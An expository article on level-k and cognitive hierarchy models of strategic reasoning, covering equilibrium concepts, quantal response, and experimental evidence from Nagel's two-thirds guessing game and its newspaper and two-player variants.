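# Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models of how people play games

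## Equilibrium and the two models that relax it

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are theories of how people play a game they are meeting for the first time. In both, each player reasons a small number of steps about what the others will do, assumes that the others reason less, and picks the best reply. The number of steps varies between players. Rosemarie Nagel, and Dale Stahl with Paul Wilson, published the first level-k models in the mid-1990s. Nagel based hers on a number-guessing experiment. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) changed what a player believes about the others and used a single number to describe how reasoning steps are distributed across the population.

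Economists use these models where Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory, predicts behavior poorly. Much of the models' appeal is the hope that researchers can estimate how far people reason in one experiment and use the same specification to predict behavior in other games. Camerer and colleagues thought an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning could give reliable predictions for many games. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey sympathetic to the approach, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) still listed portability across types of games among the questions that needed more work.

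### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a utility function that assigns a payoff to every outcome. An outcome is one action from every player, so no player controls it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a small example. Ann chooses up or down, Bob chooses left or right, and both earn 1 if the outcome is up-left or down-right and 0 otherwise. Ann has to choose without knowing what Bob will do.

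Suppose her belief assigns a probability to each of Bob's actions. Her best response is the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. Some actions are poor choices under any belief. A strategy is dominated if another strategy matches or beats it whatever the others do, and strictly dominated if the other strategy always beats it. In iterated elimination, a player who expects the others to avoid dominated strategies crosses those out, then looks for any that are dominated in the smaller game that remains.

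The following game has two players with the same three actions. Each row shows what a player earns from an action, depending on what the opponent does.

| Own action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C always earns 1, and A and B always earn more, so we can eliminate C. This also removes the payoff of 12. B now earns more than A against either remaining action (5 rather than 4, and 3 rather than 2), so we can eliminate A too, leaving only B.

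B for everyone is also the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every player best-responds to what the others actually do. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies that counters itself. One combination counters another if each player's strategy in the first earns the most that player can get against the others' strategies in the second. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which are probabilities over actions. Matching pennies has no equilibrium without mixed strategies, because one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so an opponent can beat any predictable choice.

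### Two assumptions inside one definition

Nash's definition assumes that people best-respond to their beliefs and that their beliefs about the other players are correct. Camerer and colleagues call these assumptions mutual rationality and mutual consistency. Separating them is useful because a player can satisfy either without the other. Someone who expects an opponent to choose at random, and who picks A in the game above because it has the best average payoff, has best-responded to a wrong belief.

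Best response alone often predicts very little. In Ann and Bob's game, up is a best response if Ann thinks Bob will go left, and left is a best response if Bob thinks Ann will go up. The same holds for down and right. Even if both players are rational, each knows the other is rational, and each knows that the other knows this, Ann can choose up while Bob chooses right. Assuming that their beliefs about each other are correct rules this out, but doesn't explain where those beliefs came from.

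Players can come to hold correct beliefs about each other by playing similar games many times. Crawford and colleagues report that theory and experiments both show a strong tendency for such learning to end in equilibrium. In initial play, before players get any feedback, their beliefs can be correct only if they have all reasoned to the same conclusion. Crawford and colleagues note that knowing the others are rational isn't enough for this; in general, players must also know what the others believe. The reasoning is circular, because Ann's choice depends on Bob's, which depends on what Bob expects of Ann. Players therefore have to solve for a fixed point (a set of beliefs that reproduces itself), which is demanding for someone who has just read the rules.

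Crawford and colleagues give two reasons to study initial play even though people eventually learn. First, some important games happen only once or have no close precedent, such as the American government's auction of radio spectrum. Second, in games with several equilibria, the first choices can determine which one a group settles into, and their influence can last indefinitely.

### The level-k model

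Both models keep best response and drop correct beliefs. In their place comes a chain of reasoning with a definite starting point. Level 0 is a non-strategic player, whom most applications take to choose uniformly at random, so that each of m actions has probability 1/m. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on:

choice of level k = best response to the choice of level k−1, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

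Nobody has to solve for a fixed point. Each step is an ordinary best response to something the player has already worked out.

Crawford and colleagues treat level 0 as level 1's model of other people, and as level 2's model of level 1's model, so it need not describe any actual player. When researchers estimate the shares of the levels from data, they usually find few or no level-0 players, with most players at levels 1 and 2 and perhaps some at level 3. The choice of level 0 still matters a lot because every higher level builds on it, and researchers disagree about what it should be in games where some options stand out.

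### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-3 player in the level-k model believes that everyone else is at level 2, although the population also contains level-1 players and perhaps random ones. Camerer and colleagues found this odd. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player at level k best-responds to a mixture of all the levels below. Let f(h) be the true share of level h in the population. The share that a level-k player believes to be at level h is

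g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)) for h < k, and 0 for h ≥ k.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players know the relative proportions of everyone who thinks less than they do, and ignore anyone who thinks as much or more. Camerer and colleagues justify this by citing limits on working memory and evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. They also tried a version in which players recognise others at their own level, but it reintroduces a fixed point at every level and fitted worse across five data sets.

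Under this rule, players at higher levels have more accurate beliefs. A player's total error is the sum, over all levels, of the absolute differences between believed and true shares. In the population that Camerer and colleagues favour (formula below), this error falls from 1.55 for level 1 to 0.88 for level 2 and 0.38 for level 3. With level-k beliefs in the same population, the error rises after level 2, from 1.33 to 1.50 at level 3 and 1.75 at level 4, because fewer and fewer people are exactly one level below. Camerer and colleagues concede that level-k beliefs fit their data about as well, but reject them because of this growing error and because they give implausible predictions in some games.

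That leaves the shares f(k). One could estimate each separately, at the cost of a free parameter per level. Camerer and colleagues instead reason from the effort involved. A player at level k does all the calculations of the lower levels and then combines them, so each further step is harder than the last, and the proportion of people who go on to it ought to shrink. If the ratio f(k)/f(k−1) falls in proportion to 1/k, the shares follow a Poisson distribution:

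f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Dividing f(k) by f(k−1) gives τ/k, which is the assumption again. The single parameter τ (tau) is both the mean and the variance of the levels in the population. Any τ between 1 and 2 makes level 1 the most common. The argument from effort is loose, since many other distributions also have few players at high levels, but using only one parameter worsens the fit very little. In four of five data sets, letting the share of every level up to 7 vary freely improved the log likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by less than 1 percent.

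A low level k may reflect limited reasoning ability or a low opinion of the other players, and choices alone don't show which. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, considers players with no limit on their reasoning. Each player has a label k and believes that the opponent's label is lower, with relative proportions given by f, and that a player with label 0 chooses at random. All of this is common belief among the players. A player with label k stops after at most k steps because further steps would change nothing. Liu proves that in almost all simultaneous-move games these players choose exactly as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts. Crawford and colleagues lean towards explaining low levels by players' opinions of others, but call the evidence inconclusive.

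### The example, level by level

In the game with actions A, B and C, the two models make the same prediction for level 1. Against a random opponent, A earns (4 + 2 + 12)/3 = 6 on average, B earns 4 and C earns 1, so a level-1 player chooses A. A is attractive because it earns 12 against C, an action that no strategic player would take.

At level 2 the models part. In the level-k model a level-2 player expects A for certain and answers with B, for 5 instead of 4. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, the same player still expects to meet some random opponents. Levels 0 and 1 stand in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so the beliefs are 0.4 and 0.6:

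A earns 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8

B earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6

A has a slightly higher expected payoff. A level-3 player assigns a probability of only about 0.28 to level 0 and expects everyone else to choose A, so B has the higher expected payoff (4.72 against 4.55). All higher levels also choose B.

| Level | Share of population at τ = 1.5 | Choice in the level-k model | Choice in the cognitive hierarchy |
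|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | A, B or C at random | A, B or C at random |
| 1 | 33% | A | A |
| 2 | 25% | B | A |
| 3 | 13% | B | B |
| 4 and above | 7% | B | B |

The cognitive hierarchy predicts about 66% A, 27% B and 7% C. The level-k model with the same population predicts about 41%, 52% and 7%, and equilibrium predicts that everyone chooses B. The first two models disagree about whether a quarter of the population chooses A or B, only because they assume different beliefs for level-2 players. The comparison shows neither model at its best. Researchers who use level-k normally estimate the share of each level freely, and would probably put level 0 well below 22%. In the cognitive hierarchy, the Poisson form requires some level-0 players, who also serve as the model's allowance for error. Without them, the model would give C a probability of zero, and one person choosing C would refute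 it.

Crawford and colleagues point out that in two-person games, a level-k player's choice always survives k rounds of eliminating strictly dominated strategies, though the player never performs any elimination. A cognitive hierarchy player's choice may not, because players at every level still believe that some opponents choose at random. The hierarchy model's level 2 player, for example, chooses A, which survives the first round but is eliminated in the second.

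### Whether more steps lead to equilibrium

Levels 3 and above all choose B in the table. More generally, once some level plays a pure equilibrium strategy (one without randomising), every higher level plays it too. In the level-k model, this is because each level best-responds to the level below, and the best response to an equilibrium strategy is that same strategy. Camerer and colleagues give a short proof for the cognitive hierarchy model. Suppose level k plays the equilibrium strategy, which is therefore a best response to the mixture of levels 0 to k−1. Level k+1 faces that same mixture with some level-k players added. The equilibrium strategy is a best response to both the original mixture and the level-k players. Expected payoffs are weighted averages, so it is also a best response to the new mixture.

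Raising τ without bound has a related effect, moving the cognitive hierarchy's prediction toward any Nash equilibrium that finitely many rounds of eliminating weakly dominated strategies can reach. A strategy is weakly dominated if another always does at least as well and sometimes does better. Level 1 never plays one, because its random opponents play every strategy, including those against which the dominated one does worse. A level-k player believes that levels k−1 and k−2 occur in the ratio τ/(k−1), so when τ is very large, a player at a modest level believes that nearly everyone is exactly one level below. Level 2 therefore expects almost all its opponents to have dropped weakly dominated strategies, and drops whatever has become dominated as a result. Each higher level adds another round of elimination. In the example, level 2 prefers A only while the share of level-0 opponents it expects,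 1/(1 + τ), exceeds one third, so it chooses B for any τ above 2. At τ = 4 the predicted share of B is already 91%.

Not every equilibrium is within reach. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, had students play a rescaled version of a game from Stahl and Wilson. With its actions renamed X, Y and Z, the payoffs are:

| Own action | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y | Opponent plays Z |
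|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 59 | 51 |
| Y | 91 | 27 | 51 |
| Z | 51 | 43 | 53 |

Both players choosing Z is an equilibrium, since a player who switches gets at most 51 instead of 53. But the best reply to a random opponent is Y, the best reply to Y is X, and the best reply to X is Y, so successive levels of level-k players alternate between Y and X and never reach Z. The students chose Z 63% of the time. When Rogers and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to these choices, the best value of τ was 0, meaning that no mix of thinking levels fit the data better than assuming that everyone chose at random. This is awkward for any theory built on a few steps of best response, because Z is an easy choice to notice, with a worst payoff of 43, against 27 for Y and 11 for X.

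Alternation also makes levels hard to tell apart. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple bargaining case in which the best reply to a proposal s is the rest of the total, q − s. If level 0 proposes s, level 1 proposes q − s and level 2 proposes q − (q − s) = s, so we can't tell from s whether the player took two steps or none. The game with A, B and C has a milder form of the problem, since level 2 and level 20 both choose B in the level-k model.

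### Quantal response: correct beliefs, imperfect choices

One can also relax equilibrium from the other side, by letting people make mistakes while keeping their beliefs right. Quantal response is noisy best response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The usual version is the logit formula. If U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λU(b)),

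where the sum runs over all the available actions. The parameter λ (lambda) measures precision. At λ = 0 choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows it approaches exact best response. Small mistakes are common under this rule and costly ones rare.

In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose in this noisy way and have correct beliefs about how noisy the others are. The probabilities that go into U on the right-hand side must equal the probabilities that come out on the left, so the equilibrium is a fixed point, as in Nash's definition. As the noise vanishes, the solutions approach Nash equilibria. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the concept and proved that such equilibria exist.

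The game with A, B and C shows the effect of correct beliefs. If a share c of players choose C, B's payoff minus A's is 1 − 9c, so A is the better action when more than one player in nine mistakenly plays C. With λ = 0.3, mistakes are that frequent, and the equilibrium is about 45% A, 39% B and 16% C. With λ = 1 it is 33%, 62% and 4%, and with λ = 3 it is 95% B. A cognitive hierarchy player chooses A because they believe random opponents are common, whereas a player in a quantal response equilibrium leans towards A because errors really are common and everybody knows it.

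Researchers disagree about how much quantal response equilibrium rules out. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further restrictions on the errors, it can reproduce any behaviour in any game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give an example in which one action has a payoff of 1 and another a payoff of 2. The error added to the payoff of 1 is usually +2 and occasionally a large negative number, so that it averages zero. The player therefore usually picks the worse action. They reply that applied work excludes such cases by assuming that errors are drawn independently from the same distribution for every action. With two actions, the better one must then have a probability of at least one half. The reply seems right on this point, but Crawford and colleagues still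 find the predictions unusually sensitive to the error distribution. They also doubt that people who can't solve for an ordinary equilibrium could solve for an equilibrium in choice probabilities.

The two ways of relaxing equilibrium are more closely related than they appear. Rogers and colleagues build a family of models in which players differ in precision and each believes that the others are less precise. Suppose level k has precision λ = kγ and every player knows the true proportions of the lower levels only. As γ increases, level 0 stays random while all the other levels approach exact best response, and in the limit the model becomes the cognitive hierarchy. Researchers also combine the two approaches directly, most often by adding logit errors to the choices of level-k players.

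An experiment can check which assumption fails in practice if it records beliefs as well as choices. Friedman and Ward (2020), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, did this with variants of matching pennies in which one player's prize for a particular win changed from game to game. Subjects stated their beliefs about the opponent five times per game, with no feedback in between. The same person's answers for the same game spanned 23 percentage points on average, and removing the noise in beliefs from the analysis hurt its predictions about as much as removing the noise in choices. Both assumptions also failed systematically. In every game, there was a range of stated beliefs to which subjects with the changing prize gave the wrong reply more often than not. Their opponents replied better to their own stated beliefs, but those beliefs were less accurate. They expected the other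 player to go overwhelmingly for the large prize, when actual play stayed fairly close to even. A level-1 player would go for the large prize, so these subjects held roughly the belief that the level-k model assigns to level 2.

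## Guessing two-thirds of the average

Matching pennies offers only two actions, so it is hard to tell from a single choice how many steps of reasoning led to it. Number guessing is more informative, because each further step leads to a different number. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preference of all the entrants. It is therefore a mistake to pick one's own favourites, or even the faces most people like best, because the other entrants are trying to guess the average too. Keynes believed that some people practise "the fourth, fifth, and higher degrees" of this reasoning. Camerer and colleagues take this to mean he thought few investors went beyond the third.

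Keynes's original contest cannot show how many steps of reasoning a player takes. If the aim is to match the average, a player who expects an average of 50 picks 50, and so does a player who expects everyone else to reason that way. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, therefore asked players to aim for a multiple of the average, such as two-thirds.

A French puzzle magazine, *Jeux & Stratégie*, had already run such a contest in 1981 to break a tie for first place among 4,078 of the almost 15,000 readers in a competition. The editor, Alain Ledoux, sent them new puzzles, the last of which asked for a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000,000. The number closest to two-thirds of the average would win. The average was about 134.8 million, so the target was 89.9 million, or 9% of the maximum. Roth (2009), in *Nagel's guessing/beauty contest game*, takes these figures from the economists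 Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank, who note that people playing for the first time usually choose much higher numbers. They attribute the low average to the readers, who had all solved a round of puzzles and knew that the others had too. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* recounts that Ledoux's role became known only when he entered an online version that Bühren and Frank ran for more than 6,000 chess players.

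### Why the equilibrium is zero

In the standard version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Players who tie share it. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and 66.7 weakly dominates every higher number. If nobody chooses above 66.7, the target can't exceed 44.4. If everybody expects that, it can't exceed 29.6, and so on. Twelve rounds of elimination bring the limit below 1, and leaving only 0 takes infinitely many.

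A more direct argument shows that no other equilibrium exists. Suppose the highest number anyone chooses is positive. Two-thirds of the average must be lower than this number, so a player who chose it would have a better chance of winning with a smaller one. Some player therefore has a reason to go lower unless everyone chooses 0.

With a multiplier above 1, such as 4/3, this reasoning no longer leads to a single number. No number is dominated, and in a large enough group, everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 100 are both equilibria. A player who takes a few steps from 50 still arrives at a number, 66.7 after one step and 88.9 after two.

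### Nagel's first round

Nagel ran ten sessions of 15 to 18 students each, three with a multiplier of 1/2, four with 2/3 and three with 4/3. The students sat far apart in a large classroom and played four rounds with the same group. After each round, the experimenter wrote all the chosen numbers, their average and the target on the blackboard. The winner of a round got 20 German marks (about $13), and the others got nothing beyond a fee of 5 marks for turning up.

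The last column below gives the multiplier times the average, which is the number a player had to be closest to.

| Multiplier | First-round mean | Step 1 from 50 | Step 2 from 50 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 27.05 | 25 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| 2/3 | 36.73 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 24.5 |
| 4/3 | 60.12 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 80.2 |

No student chose 0 in the first round with a multiplier of 1/2 or 2/3, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Few students chose dominated numbers. With a multiplier of 2/3, 10% chose a number above 67. The students' numbers rose with the multiplier, so they took it into account, but that alone doesn't show that they reasoned in steps.

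Nagel tested whether choices bunched around the numbers that the steps predict, 50pⁿ, where p is the multiplier and n the number of steps. She drew an interval, or neighbourhood, around each predicted number, from 50pⁿ⁺¹ᐟ⁴ to 50pⁿ⁻¹ᐟ⁴, with the ends rounded to whole numbers. The neighbourhoods and the gaps between them are about equally wide on a logarithmic scale, which suits a process of repeated multiplication. With p = 2/3, the neighbourhoods are 45–50 for step 0, 30–37 for step 1, 20–25 for step 2 and 13–16 for step 3. They cover 24 of the 38 whole numbers from 13 to 50, so more than half of random choices in that range would fall inside one. Nagel accounted for this and still found significantly more choices in the neighbourhoods than chance would produce, at the 1% level for two of the multipliers and the 5% level for the third.

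With a multiplier of 1/2 or 2/3, almost half of the students were near step 1 or step 2, and few were between the two. For all three multipliers, only 6 to 10% were at step 3 or beyond. Step 2 was also close to the best choice against that group, so about a quarter of the students with a multiplier of 2/3, and nearly 30% with 1/2, played roughly as well as possible.

The multiplier of 2/3 also helped to rule out the possibility that students were eliminating dominated numbers and stopping early, which would mean starting from 100 instead of 50. With a multiplier of 1/2, both processes lead to 25 and then 12.5, because half of 100 is 50. With 2/3, elimination leads to 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, and the choices didn't fit that pattern. With 4/3, elimination stays at 100. Nagel concluded that the students started from 50 and worked out replies to it, as the level-k model assumes.

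### Why the numbers fell in later rounds

Students lowered their number from one round to the next in 135 of 144 cases when the multiplier was 1/2, and in 163 of 201 when it was 2/3. By the fourth round, more than half of the choices at 1/2 were below 1, though only three of the 48 students chose exactly 0. When the multiplier was 4/3, the numbers rose, and 68% of students ended at 100.

The students' numbers fell from round to round mainly because their starting point fell, rather than because they learned to reason more deeply. Nagel tested for deeper reasoning by counting steps afresh in each round, starting from the previous round's average instead of from 50. If the average was 36 and the multiplier 2/3, step 1 is 24 and step 2 is 16. Deeper reasoning would have moved people to higher steps over time, but step 2 stayed the most common category. With a multiplier of 2/3, it accounted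 for 31% of choices in round two, 46% in round three and 48% in round four.

The final round fits this conclusion less well. When the target was 2/3 of the average, the share of choices at step 3 or higher rose from 19% in round three to 33% in round four. When it was 1/2, the share rose from 17% to 44%. By then the categories had also become very narrow, and choices no longer bunched around the predicted numbers, so it's doubtful that the categories still corresponded to distinct ways of thinking.

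Nagel offered a simpler account, in which players adjust after seeing what would have worked. A student's adjustment factor is their number divided by the previous average (or by 50 in round one). A student who chose 40 in round one had a factor of 0.8. If the average turned out to be 36, the target was 24 and the best factor would have been 0.48. The student's factor was too high, so the theory predicts a lower one next time, meaning a number below 0.8 × 36 = 28.8. A student whose factor was too low should raise it. Among students who hadn't won, 73% of changes went in the predicted direction. Predicting that everyone lowers the factor would have been right 58% of the time. Players can follow this rule without any beliefs about what others are thinking, which is a good reason to test models of strategic reasoning on initial play only.

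### What the two models predict

With a multiplier of 2/3, the level-k model gives the numbers that Nagel used. Level 0 averages 50, and each higher level chooses two-thirds of the previous level's number.

In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, a level-1 player also chooses 33.3. A level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, for an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and chooses two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player expects 28% at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2, for an average of 35.9, and chooses 23.9.

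| Level | Share at τ = 1.5 | Level-k choice | Cognitive hierarchy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

These calculations ignore the effect of a player's own number on the average. If the other 14 players in a group of 15 average 50, the best guess is 32.6 instead of 33.3, but Nagel saw no sign that students tried to work this out.

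The predicted population mean is about 33.5 in the cognitive hierarchy model and 30.3 in the level-k model with the same shares. Level-k choices keep shrinking towards 0 as the level rises, but high-level players in the cognitive hierarchy model know almost exactly what the population looks like, so they choose close to 22.3, two-thirds of its true average. No strategic player in this population goes below that, so a choice such as 15 has to come from level 0. Strategic players would choose lower numbers only if τ were higher.

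### Newspaper readers

Three newspaper and magazine contests in 1997 drew enough entries to show where the peaks lie. Richard Thaler ran one in the *Financial Times*, and Nagel and her colleagues ran the others in the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Readers had a week or two to answer, and the prizes were far larger than in a laboratory: two business-class tickets across the Atlantic in the *Financial Times*, about $800 in *Expansión* and about $600 in *Spektrum*. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares the results.

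The *Financial Times* had 1,476 entries with an average of 18.9, *Expansión* 3,696 with an average of 25.5, and *Spektrum* 2,728 with an average of 22.1. In each, the most popular numbers were near 33, near 22 and at the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. The researchers had much less control than in a laboratory. The instructions in the *Financial Times* contained an example in which 20 won, which may have nudged readers towards low numbers. One *Expansión* reader asked friends to enter 100 and pass on the request, hoping to win with a higher number. Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers reported running their own trial contests first, and half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, against 14% of all entrants. (The winning number was 14.7.)

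Nagel and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves and left the centres of three curves free, so that they could find the levels without assuming where the peaks were. They added a curve near 0 for people who reasoned all the way to equilibrium, and a flat distribution for level 0. For newspaper readers, the free centres were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, compared with level-k predictions of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. In the cognitive hierarchy model, Camerer and colleagues' best estimate for these readers, τ = 3, implies strategic choices of 33.3, 25.0, 20.6 and 18.2, with no peak at 22. The model gives players more accurate beliefs about others, which is a drawback here because many readers seem to have multiplied 50 by two-thirds twice and stopped.

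Neither model explains the peak at equilibrium well, because both add levels one at a time and don't allow for a jump to the end. Nagel and colleagues found no comments that described stopping at exactly four steps. After two or three steps, readers saw where the process was heading and jumped to the end, which explains the paper's title.

Nagel and colleagues also fitted the mixture to smaller groups. The centres of the curves stayed roughly the same, but the shares varied greatly:

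| Group | People | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Economics students in class | 138 | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Economics students at home | 119 | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Internet newsgroup | 150 | 25% | 12% | 19% | 13% | 30% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
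| Theorists, economists and game theory students | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt had taken a stricter approach in 1998, estimating the average and spread of level-0 choices and deriving every higher level's distribution from these, using level-k beliefs. Nagel and colleagues object that the estimated share of players at each level then depends heavily on the beliefs players are assumed to hold about each other. If level-2 players choose 26.7 instead of 22.2, for example, the same data imply a different mix of levels.

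### How τ varies between groups

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data, choosing the value that brought the predicted mean closest to the actual mean. The selection below leaves out games with unusual rules.

| Group | People | Mean choice | τ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community college students, in threes | 24 | 47.5 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 |
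| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 0.3–1.8 |
| Nagel's German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.5 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 | 0.6–1.7 |
| American high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 1.1–2.2 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 1.4–3.5 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.7 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 2.7–3.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 3.0–3.1 |
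| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 2.8–4.7 |

Over all 24 sets, the median τ is 1.30 and the mean is 1.61. (The paper's introduction calls 1.61 the median, and its table swaps the two labels, but the individual values show that 1.61 is the mean.) About half of the intervals include 1.5, which is one reason for using that value in new games.

The case for fixing τ at 1.5 is weak in this game. The model then predicts a mean of 33.5 for every group in the table, which is 9 too low for the Caltech board and 14 too high for the game theorists. Camerer and colleagues interpret the variation as a sign that people with more training or analytical skill find further steps of reasoning easier and take more of them. Higher stakes may have a similar effect. In a version with its equilibrium at 72, τ was 4.9 when the prize was $4 per person per round and 2.0 when it was $1 (the paper's text gives 5.01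 and 2.51). But only 14 people played for the higher stakes, and the intervals for the two estimates overlap slightly.

The estimated τ also varies with the multiplier. Ho, Camerer and Weigelt had groups of seven play with several multipliers. The estimate was 1.0 for a multiplier of 0.7, but between 0 and 0.1 for multipliers of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, where the average choice was about what random play would produce. Camerer and colleagues suggest that when the multiplier is above 1, people have trouble seeing that they should choose very large numbers, although they learn quickly.

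Some of the variation comes from the method. As Camerer and colleagues acknowledge, the small errors in the predicted means are no evidence for the model, because one parameter can nearly always match one mean. They consider the spread of choices a better test. The predicted and actual spreads have a correlation of 0.72 across the data sets, but some predictions are far off. In one game, the target was 0.7 times the sum of the average and 18, so a level-1 player would choose 0.7 × (50 + 18) = 47.6. The most common choice was 48, the mean was 49.5 and the standard deviation was only 7.7. Most of these 34 people look like level-1 players. Yet because 49.5 is so close to 50, matching the mean gives τ = 0.2, which implies that 82% of them chose at random and that the standard deviation should have been 26.4. For newspaper readers, the model predicts too little spread, with a standard deviation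 of 10.6 instead of 20.2. It also predicts that their most common choice would be 24, when it was 1.

### Changing the game

One variant of the game changes what players know and what they earn. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, paid players for being close to both an unknown number and a fraction of the other players' average choice, and varied the relative importance of the two. Every player received two imprecise clues to the unknown number. In some sessions everybody saw both clues, and in others one was private.

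A large share of people made choices that followed a recognisable level only when both clues were public and matching the others mattered a lot, which is when the game most resembles Nagel's. With a private clue, very few people fitted any level, and those who did at first often stopped later. A private clue makes each step of reasoning harder because a player has to estimate what the others saw before working out what they will do. Both models still predicted choices better than equilibrium in most sessions. The cognitive hierarchy model fitted slightly better than level-k and used fewer parameters.

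Reducing the game to two players is a smaller rule change but has a larger effect on the theory. *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) introduced this version. If one player chooses 10 and the other 40, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, so 10 wins. The lower number always wins because the target is below the midpoint of the two numbers. Choosing 0 is therefore weakly dominant. It wins or ties whatever the other player chooses, so neither player needs to predict the other's choice.

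Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, had 132 first-year students in Barcelona play the two-player version as their first game. Only 13 chose 0, and 28 chose a number above 50. Researchers attending economics conferences also chose numbers well above 0. In the cognitive hierarchy model, everyone at level 1 or above should choose 0, which is 78% of players when τ = 1.5. Matching the observed 10% would require a τ of about 0.1. Camerer and colleagues also found fewer zeros than the model predicts in their own two-player data.

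This is strong evidence against the claim that one specification carries over between games, because only the number of players has changed. Students probably treated the two games as the same. Someone who expects an average of 50 and multiplies it by two-thirds gets 33 in both, and their only mistake is forgetting that their own number is half of the average. Grosskopf and Nagel likewise conclude that players start from a prominent number and reply to it, without looking for dominant or dominated choices. That is close to the level-k account of the original game, except that the reply isn't really a best response.

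### Limited reasoning or a low opinion of others

Grosskopf and Nagel point out that in the game with many players, someone who can think only three steps ahead makes the same choice as a fully rational player who expects opponents to think two steps ahead.

Comments from *Spektrum* readers show that doubts about other players' reasoning do influence some guesses. Nagel and colleagues examined 50 comments that correctly described the path to equilibrium. Of these readers, 21 chose a number from 0 to 1, while the other 29 chose higher numbers because they didn't trust others to follow the argument to its end. The 21 who chose the equilibrium made the worse choice, since the winning number was 14.7. But most of the 50 chose numbers below 10, so even the sceptical readers don't account for the peaks at 33 and 22.

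In the two-player game, 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does, so beliefs about the opponent don't matter. Yet 90% of players didn't choose 0, and Grosskopf and Nagel infer from this that limited reasoning is also the main reason people choose higher numbers in games with many players. They had students play both versions. Students who first played ten rounds in pairs, seeing the opponent's number each time, mostly learned to choose 0 (25 of 34 in the last round). Most of them then chose higher numbers in a large group, which makes sense if they doubted that the others would choose 0. Students who played in the large group first also chose higher numbers when they switched to pairs, where such doubts don't justify choosing above 0.

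Their inference is slightly too strong. Someone who misses the dominant choice in a pair overlooks their own effect on the average, which hardly matters in a group of 18. That person could still be able to reason through many steps about other people.

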